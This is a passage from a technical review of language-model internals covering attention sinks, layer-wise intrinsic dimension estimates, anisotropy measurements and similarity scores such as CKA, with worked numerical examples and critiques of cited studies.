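| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head, set by the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

The second and third rows show that sinks can form without very large activations, and the fifth shows that very large activations can form with few sinks. Neither sinks nor very large activations are necessary for accurate prediction. Sun and colleagues give one value per setting, so a small difference such as 46.0% against 44.7% may be due to the seed, but tenfold changes in the largest activation are harder to attribute to it.

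These results seem to contradict the experiment on Llama 3 8B, in which removing the massive activation removed the sinks. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the activation after Llama 3 had already learned to use it, whereas the retrained models could learn another way to make the first token stand out.

The gate lets a head reduce its own output, so the head no longer needs a sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced the gate, which Rizwan and colleagues report cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% in a 15-billion-parameter model. Sun and colleagues' result agrees with this. In Rizwan and colleagues' small models, however, the gate lowered sink mass only from 0.316 to 0.261, well within the spread between seeds. The average gate value in these models was 0.69, compared with 0.12 in the original study, so they had not learned to close the gate.

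Changing the optimiser can also remove the large values. McClendon and colleagues cite *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025), which replaced Adam with an optimiser chosen to avoid preferred coordinates. It trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, and the model did not develop the usual outliers.

Massive activations and attention sinks are therefore not universal properties of transformers. The evidence supports the claim that, with enough training, transformers usually develop both at the first token if they normalise the input to each block, train with Adam and predict every next token. Testing another Llama or Qwen model with these features would add little evidence for this claim. Training with a new seed could still produce a result that contradicts the part about the first token. The claim should not specify particular channel numbers.

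## The rise and fall of intrinsic dimension across layers

Intrinsic dimension is a coarse statistic that gives the number of coordinates needed to describe, locally, the cloud of points formed by a layer's representations. It usually peaks in the middle layers of a language model, the same layers where a first token with a very large vector can make the representations appear to occupy very few directions.

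A sheet of paper curled into a loose roll has an intrinsic dimension of 2. Each point on the sheet has three coordinates in the surrounding space, but two coordinates measured along the paper are enough to locate it.

The answer also depends on scale. Under a microscope, the paper has a visible thickness, which adds a third dimension. From across the room, the turns of the roll merge into a solid cylinder, which is also three-dimensional. The sheet looks two-dimensional only at scales larger than its thickness and smaller than the gap between turns.

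### Estimating the dimension from two neighbours

The vectors of a language model have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so researchers estimate their intrinsic dimension from the distances between points. The two-nearest-neighbour estimator (TwoNN), which Facco and colleagues published in 2017, needs only two distances per point. Let r₁ be the distance from point i to its nearest neighbour, r₂ the distance to its second nearest, and μᵢ = r₂ / r₁. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, gives the estimate for n points as

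d = n / Σ ln μᵢ.

The formula follows from how volume grows with distance. If points are spread evenly around point i, its nearest neighbour is equally likely to lie anywhere inside the ball that extends to its second nearest. In d dimensions, a ball of half the radius has 1/2ᵈ of the volume. The chance that the second neighbour is at least twice as far away as the first is therefore 1/4 in two dimensions and about one in a million in 20. More generally, the chance that μ exceeds x is x⁻ᵈ. The average of ln μ is then 1/d, so d is the reciprocal of that average.

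Here are two invented sets of five points.

| Ratios μ | Sum of ln μ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 3.3 | 2.49 | 5 / 2.49 = 2.0 |
| 1.01, 1.02, 1.04, 1.06, 1.12 | 0.24 | 5 / 0.24 = 20.8 |

The random error of such an estimate is about d/√n, which is 45% of d for five points and 1% for 10,000 independent ones. The second row shows a problem that is harder to reduce. In 20 dimensions, a point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far from it, so a little noise in the vectors can change the ratios considerably.

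A later method, the generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator (GRIDE), extends TwoNN to more distant neighbours. It uses the ratio of the distances to the 2k-th and k-th neighbours, so k = 1 gives TwoNN. Researchers can vary k to look for a range of scales over which the estimate stays roughly constant.

### The peak in five language models

Researchers first found this pattern in image classifiers. According to Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Ansuini and colleagues found in 2019 that intrinsic dimension rises in the early layers of deep networks and falls towards the output. In 2023, Valeriani and colleagues extended the work to transformers for images and proteins, and ran a preliminary test of one language model on one dataset.

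Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied language models more thoroughly in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They used five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters (OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral), all with 32 layers and 4,096 channels. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three corpora (novels, the Pile and Wikipedia articles) and split each corpus's sequences into five sets of 10,000. They then applied GRIDE to the residual-stream vector of the last token at every layer.

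The estimates were in the tens, far below 4,096. In all five models they rose to a peak and then fell. The peak started around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, except in OPT, where it lasted from about layer 17 to 23. A second, usually lower peak appeared near the output. Halving or doubling k hardly changed the curves, and sequences of 128 tokens gave very similar results in the two models that Cheng and colleagues checked.

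To test whether the peak depends on meaningful text, they shuffled the tokens of each corpus before cutting it into sequences. This keeps the frequency of every token but destroys grammar and meaning. On the shuffled text, the dimension stayed low at all layers. The comparison is imperfect because they chose the scale k separately for each kind of text. For Llama on the novels, k was 32 for normal text and 128 for shuffled text, but a fourfold change in scale is unlikely to explain the missing peak in all five models.

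Cheng and colleagues also report that untrained models have no peak. Their evidence is a series of Pythia checkpoints in which the dimension grows at every layer during training and the profile becomes more peaked. The earliest checkpoint they list is step 512, after about a billion tokens, so the series shows that the peak develops during training but does not include a model with random weights.

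### What the peak layers predict

Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on the vectors of each layer. On two tasks about the surface of the text, identifying a sentence's length and which of 1,000 words it contains, accuracy fell as the dimension rose. Three other tasks involved detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, whether a random word had replaced a noun or verb, and whether two clauses were in the wrong order. Accuracy on these reached or came close to its maximum in the layers where dimension peaked, as did accuracy at recognising toxic comments and the sentiment of film reviews. Vectors from these layers were also good predictors of which texts another model would represent as similar.

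The position of the peak might indicate how good a model is. Across 15 combinations of model and corpus, an earlier peak went with better next-token prediction (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.01). The height of the peak was more weakly related to prediction (p = 0.09). These p-values treat the 15 combinations as independent, although they come from only five models. With five independent points, a correlation of 0.65 would not be statistically significant.

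A peak in intrinsic dimension and a change in accuracy at the same depth may have a common cause without one producing the other. A later study, *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), therefore removed one layer at a time and counted how often the predicted next token stayed the same. The sentences either joined four clauses with "and" or nested them with "that". In four of six models, removing a layer within the peak was especially disruptive. In Qwen, the most sensitive layers for nested sentences came just after the peak, and in Gemma, the effect was stronger for the sentences with "and". Two other grammatical contrasts showed no such sensitivity in the middle layers. The layers within the peak seem to matter for nested clauses in most models, but this doesn't show that their high dimension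 is the reason.

### New models, another estimator and another team

Before studying grammar, Baroni and colleagues repeated the basic measurement on 50,000 Wikipedia sequences of 100 words. They estimated intrinsic dimension with TwoNN instead of GRIDE, and replaced OPT and the older OLMo with Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and a newer OLMo. Intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers of all six models, and OLMo, Pythia and Qwen had another peak near the output. The middle-layer peak therefore appeared again with a different estimator, a different sequence length and several new models, but the replication was not fully independent because two of the researchers had worked on the original study.

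Mabrok measured six smaller models and, like Baroni and colleagues, found that the intrinsic dimension rises towards the middle layers and then falls. He applied two estimators to the same vectors. The second, Levina and Bickel's maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE), uses the distances to more than two neighbours.

| Model | Channels | Peak, TwoNN | Peak, MLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
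| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

The highest peak measured with TwoNN is only 15% above the lowest. Mabrok considers this remarkably consistent, given that the number of channels varies almost threefold. But the choice of estimator matters more than the choice of model, since MLE gives values 20% to 39% higher than TwoNN. Mabrok attributes the gap to an upward bias of MLE in finite samples, whereas Osman and colleagues say MLE tends to underestimate high dimensions. Since the true dimension is unknown, we can't tell from the data which estimator is closer.

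Each layer also had only about 1,800 vectors, taken from every position in the sampled passages. Some of a token's nearest neighbours may come from the same passage, so the vectors are not independent.

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) is the most independent check on language models, and it used a different kind of text: multiple-choice questions. It applied TwoNN, MLE and GRIDE to 28 models at the token where the model chooses its answer. Intrinsic dimension showed a clear hump across layers in the outputs of the neuron blocks, but changed more gradually in the residual stream, which the other studies measured. A "mid-layer peak" can therefore look quite different depending on where in the layer the vectors come from. For most models, the peak roughly coincided with the layer at which a confident answer first became readable.

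### A profile based on principal components

*Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (Kim, 2026) covers 58 models from 14 families but defines the dimension differently. Kim records the activations of all neurons in a block and finds their principal components (the directions of greatest variation). The dimension is the smallest number of components needed to rebuild the activations with an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to the originals. Dividing this number by the number of neurons gives a share that can be compared between models.

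In 44 of the 58 models (76%), the middle third of the layers had a higher average share than the outer thirds. Kim measured Qwen3-8B on six corpora of 100,000 tokens each to see whether the curve depends on the text. The curves from the five English corpora correlated with one another at 0.953 to 0.990. Chinese web text raised the average share by 0.064, but its curve had a similar shape and correlated with the English curves at 0.941 to 0.993.

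These correlations come from one model, Qwen3-8B, which has an unusually pronounced profile. The share varies across its layers with a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.06 in OLMo-2-7B, which has no middle-layer rise. If corpora caused the same absolute differences in OLMo-2-7B, its curves would correlate at only about 0.7. The result is good evidence that English and Chinese text give the same profile in Qwen3-8B, but it does not establish this for models with flatter curves.

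OLMo-2-7B is one of 14 exceptions, about half of which are models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. The others include Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-13B, all of which had a middle-layer peak in the nearest-neighbour studies. The two kinds of study measure different things, so this is not a failed replication. Even within OLMo-2-7B, Kim's measure gives a middle-heavy profile for the vectors that the neuron blocks add to the residual stream, but not for the neurons' own activations.

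The two measures differ mainly in how they treat curved shapes. Principal components are straight directions through the whole cloud of points. The curled sheet extends in all three directions of the room, so rebuilding it accurately takes three components, while an ant's two nearest neighbours still indicate two dimensions. The gap is far larger in language models. In Qwen2.5-3B, Kim's measure averages 61% of the neurons, or more than 6,000 components, whereas nearest-neighbour estimates are in the tens. Kim notes that principal components did not reproduce the rise and fall at all in the image classifiers of 2019.

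Training also appears to move the two measures in opposite directions. With random weights, Qwen2.5-3B needs about 91% of its components, and the share is not higher in the middle layers. Training lowers the share overall and makes it higher in the middle layers. In Cheng and colleagues' Pythia checkpoints, the nearest-neighbour dimension rises during training. Two studies that used different measures and reported only that "dimension" increases or decreases would seem to contradict each other.

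Kim's profile can also change with the criterion for an accurate reconstruction. Instead of using the cosine criterion, one can count the components needed to explain a fixed share of the variance. The two criteria gave almost the same curve for Qwen2.5-3B (r = 0.975), but their curves for Gemma-3-4B correlated at only 0.31. In a few layers, a single direction accounts for over 90% of the variance, so very few components meet the variance criterion. Meeting the cosine criterion still takes many more, because they must reproduce the direction of each vector.

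### Local and global neighbourhoods

A nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension depends on which points are neighbours. For example, Osman and colleagues found that in natural text, vectors for nouns had a clearly higher dimension than vectors for prepositions in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. But the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. With 25 words of each kind and 400 examples per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

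To find out why, they kept the number of examples at 10,000 but varied the number of different nouns at the end of the text from 1 to 10,000. Vectors for the same word tend to lie close together. With 25 nouns there are 400 examples of each, so a point's 128 nearest neighbours can all be examples of the same noun. The estimate then describes how one word's vector varies with context, which Osman and colleagues call the local regime. With 1,000 nouns there are ten examples of each, so at least 119 of the 128 neighbours belong to other nouns. In this global regime, the estimate describes how different words are arranged.

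The change begins when the number of examples per word equals the rank of the farther neighbour that the estimator uses. For N examples, n different words and neighbour rank K, this means

n = N / K.

With 10,000 examples and K = 128, the change begins at about 78 nouns. The prediction held for every value of K and in all eight models tested. Sample size can therefore affect the result. With 100 nouns and K = 128, a sample of 10,000 mixes the two regimes, while a sample of 20,000 provides 200 examples per noun and falls in the local regime. Using fewer different nouns gave a higher dimension in the local regime and a lower one in the global regime.

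The middle-layer peak appeared in both regimes, which is good evidence that it is not a by-product of the sampling. The evidence for the peak near the output is weaker. At the point of change, Osman and colleagues saw a sharp second peak that they regard as an artefact. Examples of the same word are less tightly clustered in the late layers, so an estimate that was local in earlier layers becomes partly global. The late peaks in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen may have a similar cause, since some final words occur hundreds of times in natural text and others only once. Repeating those measurements with a controlled set of final words would test this.

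More data alone does not remove the dependence on scale, because halving the typical distance between neighbours in 20 dimensions takes about a million (2²⁰) times as many points. So in practice the estimates always describe fairly wide neighbourhoods.

"Local" and "global" can also refer to how an estimator combines the points. MLE computes a dimension around each point and then averages, while TwoNN fits one value to all the ratios μ. Suppose half the points lie in a region of dimension 10 and half in a region of dimension 30. Averaging the local values gives 20 and TwoNN gives 15, neither of which is the dimension of either region. TwoNN gives the lower value because it averages ln μ, which averages 1/10 in the first region and 1/30 in the second.

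According to Osman and colleagues, Schulte and Rügamer argued in 2026, from theory and experiments, that the common estimators do not track the true intrinsic dimension of neural representations. If so, the agreement between studies could still be real but reflect something else, such as how strongly the points cluster. Researchers cannot determine what a curve measures by replicating it with the same family of estimators.

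### Shape, location and value

The shape of the curve has replicated better than the rest of the finding. Cheng, Baroni, Mabrok and their colleagues found that intrinsic dimension rose in the middle layers of every model they measured on ordinary text. Baroni and colleagues also tested sentences built from a template, such as "The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold", but on these the dimension mostly declined from layer to layer. They suspect that the varied final words shaped this curve. A claim about the peak should therefore specify that it applies to running text and to a nearest-neighbour estimator.

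The location of the peak in intrinsic dimension is stable within a model but less so between models. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the peak started at nearly the same layer of a given model for all three corpora. But OPT's peak started about ten layers later than those of the other four models, which have the same number of layers. The finding that the peak falls somewhere between the early and late layers therefore replicates across models, but a more specific location, such as around layer 7, does not.

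The value of the intrinsic dimension does not carry over from one study to another. It depends on the estimator, the mixture of final words and the kind of text. Baroni and colleagues found the highest dimensions for their 100-word Wikipedia sequences, lower ones for 18-word constructed sentences and the lowest for sentences of 8 to 13 words. Length may not be the main reason, since it mattered little for Cheng and colleagues and the constructed sentences also draw on a small vocabulary. The order of magnitude is more dependable, as all the nearest-neighbour estimates are far below the number of channels.

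Each of these profiles comes from a single training run of a released model. The models differ in seed as well as in architecture and data, so the seed is unlikely to determine whether there is a peak, but it might move the peak by a few layers or change its height. To test whether Mabrok's estimate of 21.7 for Pythia-160M is typical of that architecture, the same estimator could be applied to the ten PolyPythias runs of that size.

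## Anisotropy: a summary that depends on model family and on a few channels

Anisotropy is the tendency of a layer's vectors to point in similar directions. Researchers usually measure it as the average cosine similarity between the vectors of tokens drawn at random from a large body of text. Unlike intrinsic dimension, this average requires no choice of estimator or neighbourhood. Vectors with random directions have an average cosine similarity of 0, so a clearly positive value counts as anisotropy.

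In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh reported that the vectors inside three language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, are highly anisotropic. Papers on transformers, such as *Shrink the longest* (2025), still cite this finding as background. ELMo is a recurrent network, so the 2019 results already suggested that anisotropy is not limited to transformers.

### One constant channel among 768

Suppose a layer has 768 channels. In 767 of them, the values are independent from token to token, with mean 0 and variance 1. The last channel is 50 for every token. For the vectors x and y of two tokens,

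x · y ≈ 50² = 2,500

‖x‖ ‖y‖ ≈ 50² + 767 = 3,267

cosine ≈ 2,500 / 3,267 = 0.77.

The layer looks strongly anisotropic because one of its 768 channels has a value of 50 for every token, although the other 767 have nothing in common between tokens. Subtracting the average vector removes that shared value and brings the anisotropy score down to 0.

Biś and colleagues subtracted the average from the vectors of real language models in 2021 and obtained almost perfect isotropy. This outcome is nearly guaranteed by the definition of the score. If every vector is first scaled to length 1, the average cosine over all pairs (counting each vector with itself) equals

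‖average of the scaled vectors‖².

The score therefore measures only how strongly the vectors share a mean direction. If the last channel were 50 for half the tokens and −50 for the rest, any two tokens would have a cosine of about 0.77 or −0.77. The average cosine would be 0, and subtracting the mean would change nothing.

The score also doesn't show how many channels are responsible. An offset of about 1.8 in all 768 channels also gives 0.77, because rotating the vectors leaves their cosines unchanged. If the largest channel is dropped, the score falls to 0 when that channel holds the whole offset and stays at 0.77 when all channels share it.

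BERT seems closer to the first case. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (Ding, Martinkus and colleagues, 2021) reports that two other teams found large values in the same two channels of almost all of BERT's vectors, which makes every pair look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) likewise argued that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate measurements of anisotropy. A massive activation at the first token alone would hardly affect the average similarity, because each vector counts equally whatever its length.

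Other summaries can give very different results for the same vectors. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) uses the effective rank, exp(−Σ p_k log p_k), where p_k is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of all of them. For the example with one constant channel, the effective rank is about 643 out of 768, so the layer looks nearly full-rank. If p_k is computed from squared singular values, as in Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' entropy, the effective rank is about 8, and the same layer looks almost collapsed.

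### The argument that self-attention causes anisotropy

An early explanation attributed anisotropy to rare tokens. At each step, training raises the score of the correct next token and lowers all the others. A rare token is almost never correct, so its vector gets nearly the same push every time. Gao et al. (2019) and Biś et al. (2021) argued that these repeated pushes make representations drift in a common direction.

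Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, tested this on models that build their input from characters or bytes, which should make rare tokens much less of a problem. All of them were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer. The ones that also predict characters or bytes seemed even more anisotropic than the others.

They then measured transformers for speech and images. In the three speech models, every layer had an average cosine of at least 0.2. Of the four image models, MiT appeared isotropic and ViT had a low average cosine in every layer. They also measured five networks that they classed as convolutional, and only ResNet-50 was anisotropic. One of the four isotropic networks, CvT, is a transformer with added convolutions. So some models with attention are isotropic, and at least two models without it, ResNet-50 and ELMo, are anisotropic.

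Godey and colleagues also asked whether a shared drift explains the anisotropy in all these models. They correlated the average cosine with the length of the average vector across each model's layers. For several models, including the speech model HuBERT, they found no significant correlation and concluded that drift is not always responsible. However, a high average cosine always reflects a shared mean direction, as the formula above shows. The correlation can be missing because the lengths of individual vectors also differ between layers. If the average vector grows from length 10 to 20 while the individual vectors grow from 20 to 80, the average cosine falls from 0.25 to 0.06.

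*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) expands the study and interprets this test differently. In the 2023 version, drift explains the anisotropy of some convolutional image models but not that of image transformers. In the 2024 version, the correlation is generally absent in the convolutional models and present in the transformers. The models and the test appear to be the same in both versions.

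#### Untrained layers and attention during training

Both versions include an experiment on a single transformer block with BERT's random initial weights. Godey and colleagues fed it 16 sequences of 512 random embedding vectors, adding the same vector b to each vector. The average cosine was slightly higher after the block than before it, whatever the length of b, so some anisotropy arises without training. The attention weights also concentrated on fewer tokens as b grew, although the effect was small when b was short.

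This suggested that a common drift helps attention heads to focus, so training for focused attention might produce anisotropy. A head scores token j for token i by taking the dot product of i's query and j's key. Godey and colleagues tracked the queries and keys of a MultiBERTs model during training. In almost all heads, the average query and the average key came to point in the same or opposite directions, while attention became more focused. Other MultiBERTs seeds showed similar trends.

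The alignment of the two averages cannot itself focus attention, however. Write each query as the average query q̄ plus a deviation qᵢ, and each key as the average key k̄ plus a deviation kⱼ. The score is then

q̄·k̄ + qᵢ·k̄ + q̄·kⱼ + qᵢ·kⱼ.

For a given token i, the first two terms are the same for every j, and softmax ignores anything added equally to all scores. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 give the weights 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and so do scores of 11, 12 and 13. Alignment enlarges only the first term, so it doesn't change the attention weights. A long average query can focus attention through the third term by making all tokens favour the same keys, as with an attention sink. Godey and colleagues say they show correlations rather than causes and have not proved that focused attention requires anisotropy.

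### Pythia as a counterexample

In *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) reported that the larger Pythia models have isotropic representations. Kulkarni and colleagues also found low average cosines in the final layer of small models they trained themselves. These models use the OLMo design but share Pythia's training data, the Pile, so the two results are not fully independent.

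The two papers measured different parts of the models. According to Kulkarni and colleagues, Machina and Mercer studied the final layer and the unembedding matrix, which turns the last vector into a score for each possible next token. Godey and colleagues measured every layer, and one layer with a high average cosine was enough for them to call a model anisotropic. A model with a high average cosine in its middle layers and a low one in its final layer would support both papers.

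The cosines can also depend on whether researchers take the final vectors before or after the last normalisation, which multiplies each channel by a learned gain. In the example with 768 channels, a gain of 0.02 on the constant channel and 1 on the others would lower the average cosine from 0.77 to almost 0. The Pythia result therefore refutes the claim that all transformers produce anisotropic final representations, but not the weaker claim that most have an anisotropic layer somewhere. Measuring every layer of the PolyPythias in the same way would test the weaker claim and show how much the answer varies between seeds.

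A third group found anisotropy in Pythia, but in its gradients (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*). They propose that frequent tokens play a larger role than rare ones. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of frequent tokens moved less during training, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and movement. In two EuroBERT models, the correlations were −0.2 and 0.1.

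Bernas and colleagues argue that this concentration favours a few directions, which training then amplifies. In ten models, they found the directions along which early activations vary most and measured how much of the gradient lay in them. Early in training, these directions often held at least ten times as much gradient energy as others. Some of this difference would appear even with random error signals, because the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of error signals multiplied by activations, so it is larger where the activations vary more. Repeating the measurement with shuffled error signals would show how much of the effect arises this way.

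### Six embedding tables and one outlier

*Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) compared the input embedding tables of six recent models, reporting the length of the average vector and the average cosine. No layer has processed these vectors yet, so they provide no direct evidence about attention. If the vectors in a table have similar lengths, their typical length is roughly the length of the average vector divided by the square root of the average cosine. The last column gives this estimate.

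| Model | Length of average vector | Average cosine | Implied typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.99 | 0.05 | 98 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 2.18 | 0.45 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.26 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 1.3 |

Shravan's conclusion that GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model, leaving out SmolLM2, holds only for the length of the average vector. By average cosine, GPT-OSS-120B ranks fourth of the six. Multiplying a whole embedding table by 10 makes the average vector ten times longer without changing any cosine. Judging by the last column, GPT-OSS-120B seems to stand apart mainly because its embedding vectors are so long. SmolLM2 has the highest average cosine by far. Shravan attributes this to its small size and limited training, but comparing single models that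 differ in many ways cannot confirm the cause.

### Training settings and performance

Kulkarni and colleagues systematically varied training settings within one model family. They trained 108 models with 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters on 8 to 128 billion tokens. Their main measure was the effective rank of the unembedding matrix.

| Change in training | Effective rank | Prediction loss |
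|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Depends on model size |
| Higher learning rate | Hardly changes | Improves in small models, worsens in larger ones |
| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak instead of 0% to 1% | Rises | Worsens |
| More training tokens | Rises | Improves |

In the last row, batch size varies along with the amount of data. Kulkarni and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed, so models trained on more tokens also had larger batches, which raise the effective rank by themselves.

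Average cosine in the unembedding matrix also varied widely and was high in models trained with weak weight decay. Low-rank matrices tended to have high average cosines, but some high-rank matrices did too. The final-layer representations changed much less. A study could therefore find that weight decay has a large effect on a model's geometry or hardly any, depending on whether it examines the unembedding matrix or the final-layer representations.

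Models with a higher effective rank usually predicted text better, but the relation was loose. Among models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from about 40% to 80% of its maximum. Effective rank also did not reliably predict how well a model learned Python code in further training, and it predicted loss on unfamiliar text less well than loss on familiar text did. However, compression to lower numerical precision damaged the smallest models more when their effective rank was very low.

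A finding from a single model family can mislead. In Pythia-14M, loss worsens late in training just as the effective rank drops sharply, and earlier studies of Pythia concluded that low rank causes the decline in performance. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo-style model with the same configuration, except that attention and the feedforward block ran one after the other instead of in parallel. Neither the decline nor the drop in rank occurred. Another OLMo-style model, trained with small batches on fewer tokens, ended with a low rank but no decline. The decline is therefore not a general property of small language models, but it is unlikely to be an accident of one Pythia run, since accuracy also fell during training across seeds of the smaller PolyPythias.

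Changing isotropy directly is a better test of its value than comparing finished models. Ding and colleagues applied methods meant to increase isotropy while fine-tuning BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on nine language tasks. Only two of about 100 comparisons showed a significant improvement, roughly what chance would produce. In a translation model, the most forceful method raised one isotropy score from 0.88 to 1.00, but the model's English-to-Romanian translation score fell from 26.2 to 22.9. This method may have harmed the model in ways unrelated to isotropy, but the results still don't support the idea that anisotropy is a defect worth correcting.

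### How much related models add

BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and the MultiBERTs share most of their design, and all learned by filling in masked words or imitating a model that did. Their agreement on anisotropy is therefore worth less than the number of models suggests. If n models come in families of m, and results within a family correlate at ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models when we estimate an average over families. With ρ = 0.9, twenty models from four families of five count as only 4.3. Training more seeds of BERT would make its own average cosine more precise but would reveal little about Pythia. Agreement among related models is weak evidence for a law about transformers, and one new family was enough to overturn the claim that their final representations are always anisotropic.

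## Similarity scores between different models

Average cosine similarity describes one layer of one network. To find out whether two networks represent the same inputs similarly, researchers need a score that compares two layers directly, even if the layers differ in width (the number of channels). They cannot compare the vectors channel by channel.

To compare layers of different widths, researchers run the same n inputs through both networks and compare the relations between the inputs. Each layer gives an n × n table, whatever its width, in which entry (i, j) is the dot product of the layer's vectors for inputs i and j.

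Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Bali and colleagues applied to the residual stream, is the cosine similarity of two such tables, each read as one long vector. Let X hold one layer's vectors, with a row per input and a column per channel, after subtracting each channel's average. Let Y hold the other layer's vectors in the same form. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give the formula

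CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose four inputs have the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in one network and (2, 0, 0), (−2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1) in another. If these vectors are the rows of X and Y, then ‖XᵀY‖² is 20, ‖XᵀX‖ is 2.83 and ‖YᵀY‖ is 8.25, so CKA is 20 / 23.3 = 0.86. The score is below 1 because the second network doubles the distance between the first two inputs but not between the last two.

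The other common score is the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each input i, let N_X(i) and N_Y(i) be the k inputs closest to it in each layer. Then

overlap = (1/n) × Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

If three of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, that input contributes 0.3.

Rotating a layer changes neither CKA nor neighbour overlap. A rotation R turns X into XR, and the table of dot products becomes XR(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, which is the original table. All distances between inputs can be calculated from this table, so the neighbours stay the same too. Two runs that differed only by a rotation, as McCann proposes, would score 1 on both measures. Neighbour overlap also stays the same under any change that keeps the order of the distances, such as squaring them all, but such a change can lower CKA.

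### Telling a new seed from a different layer

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, asked whether similarity scores respond to the differences that matter. They used ten 12-layer BERT models that differed only in pretraining seed. They reasoned that a good score should rate layer 7 of one run as closer to layer 7 of another run than to distant layers of its own run.

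They compared CKA with two alternatives. Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) finds directions in the two layers whose values correlate strongly, then averages the correlations, giving more weight to directions that account for more of the representation. The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the difference left after a best-fitting rotation like McCann's.

PWCCA failed the test because it gave a larger distance between layer 7 in two different runs than between layer 7 and any other layer in the same run. CKA could distinguish layer 7 of another run from layers 4 and 10 of the same run, and the Procrustes distance could distinguish layers four or five apart.

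A second test reversed the ranking. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the damaged layer was further from the original than the last layer of a BERT trained from another seed. They then trained a probe to recognise sentiment from what remained. The probe was 80% accurate on the intact layer, where guessing would give 50%.

| Score | Components deleted before the damage exceeds a change of seed | Probe accuracy at that point |
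|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

CKA stays high despite so much damage because it depends on the squares of the variances. Suppose one direction in a layer has a variance of 100 and 99 others have a variance of 1 each. Deleting the 99 removes about half of the total variance, but the CKA between the damaged and intact layers is still 0.995. A high CKA between two runs therefore shows mainly that their few highest-variance directions agree.

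Seeds can change what a model does, so a score that varies with the seed may be detecting a real difference in behavior. Among 100 BERT models fine-tuned with different seeds, accuracy on one unfamiliar test ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. The gap in accuracy between each model and the most accurate one correlated with the distance between them on familiar text, at 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. When both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds varied, no score reached a correlation of 0.25 on either of two other tests.

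### Differences between runs that more data does not remove

Mehrer and colleagues (2020) studied such individual differences between networks with an approach inspired by neuroscience, where researchers often use representational similarity analysis. This method tabulates how dissimilar a system's responses to each pair of stimuli are, then correlates the tables of two systems. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) cite Mehrer's and Ding's work as evidence that networks trained from different seeds differ measurably in their representations, and analyse one possible cause.

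If a network computes its output as Wh from an internal vector h, the output stays the same when h becomes Vh and W becomes WV⁻¹, for any invertible matrix V. For example, a channel may be twice as large in one run as in another, with half the output weight. Unlike a rotation, this difference in scale changes the distances between the internal vectors for different inputs. The two networks in the four-input example could differ only in this way, so their outputs may be identical even though their CKA is 0.86.

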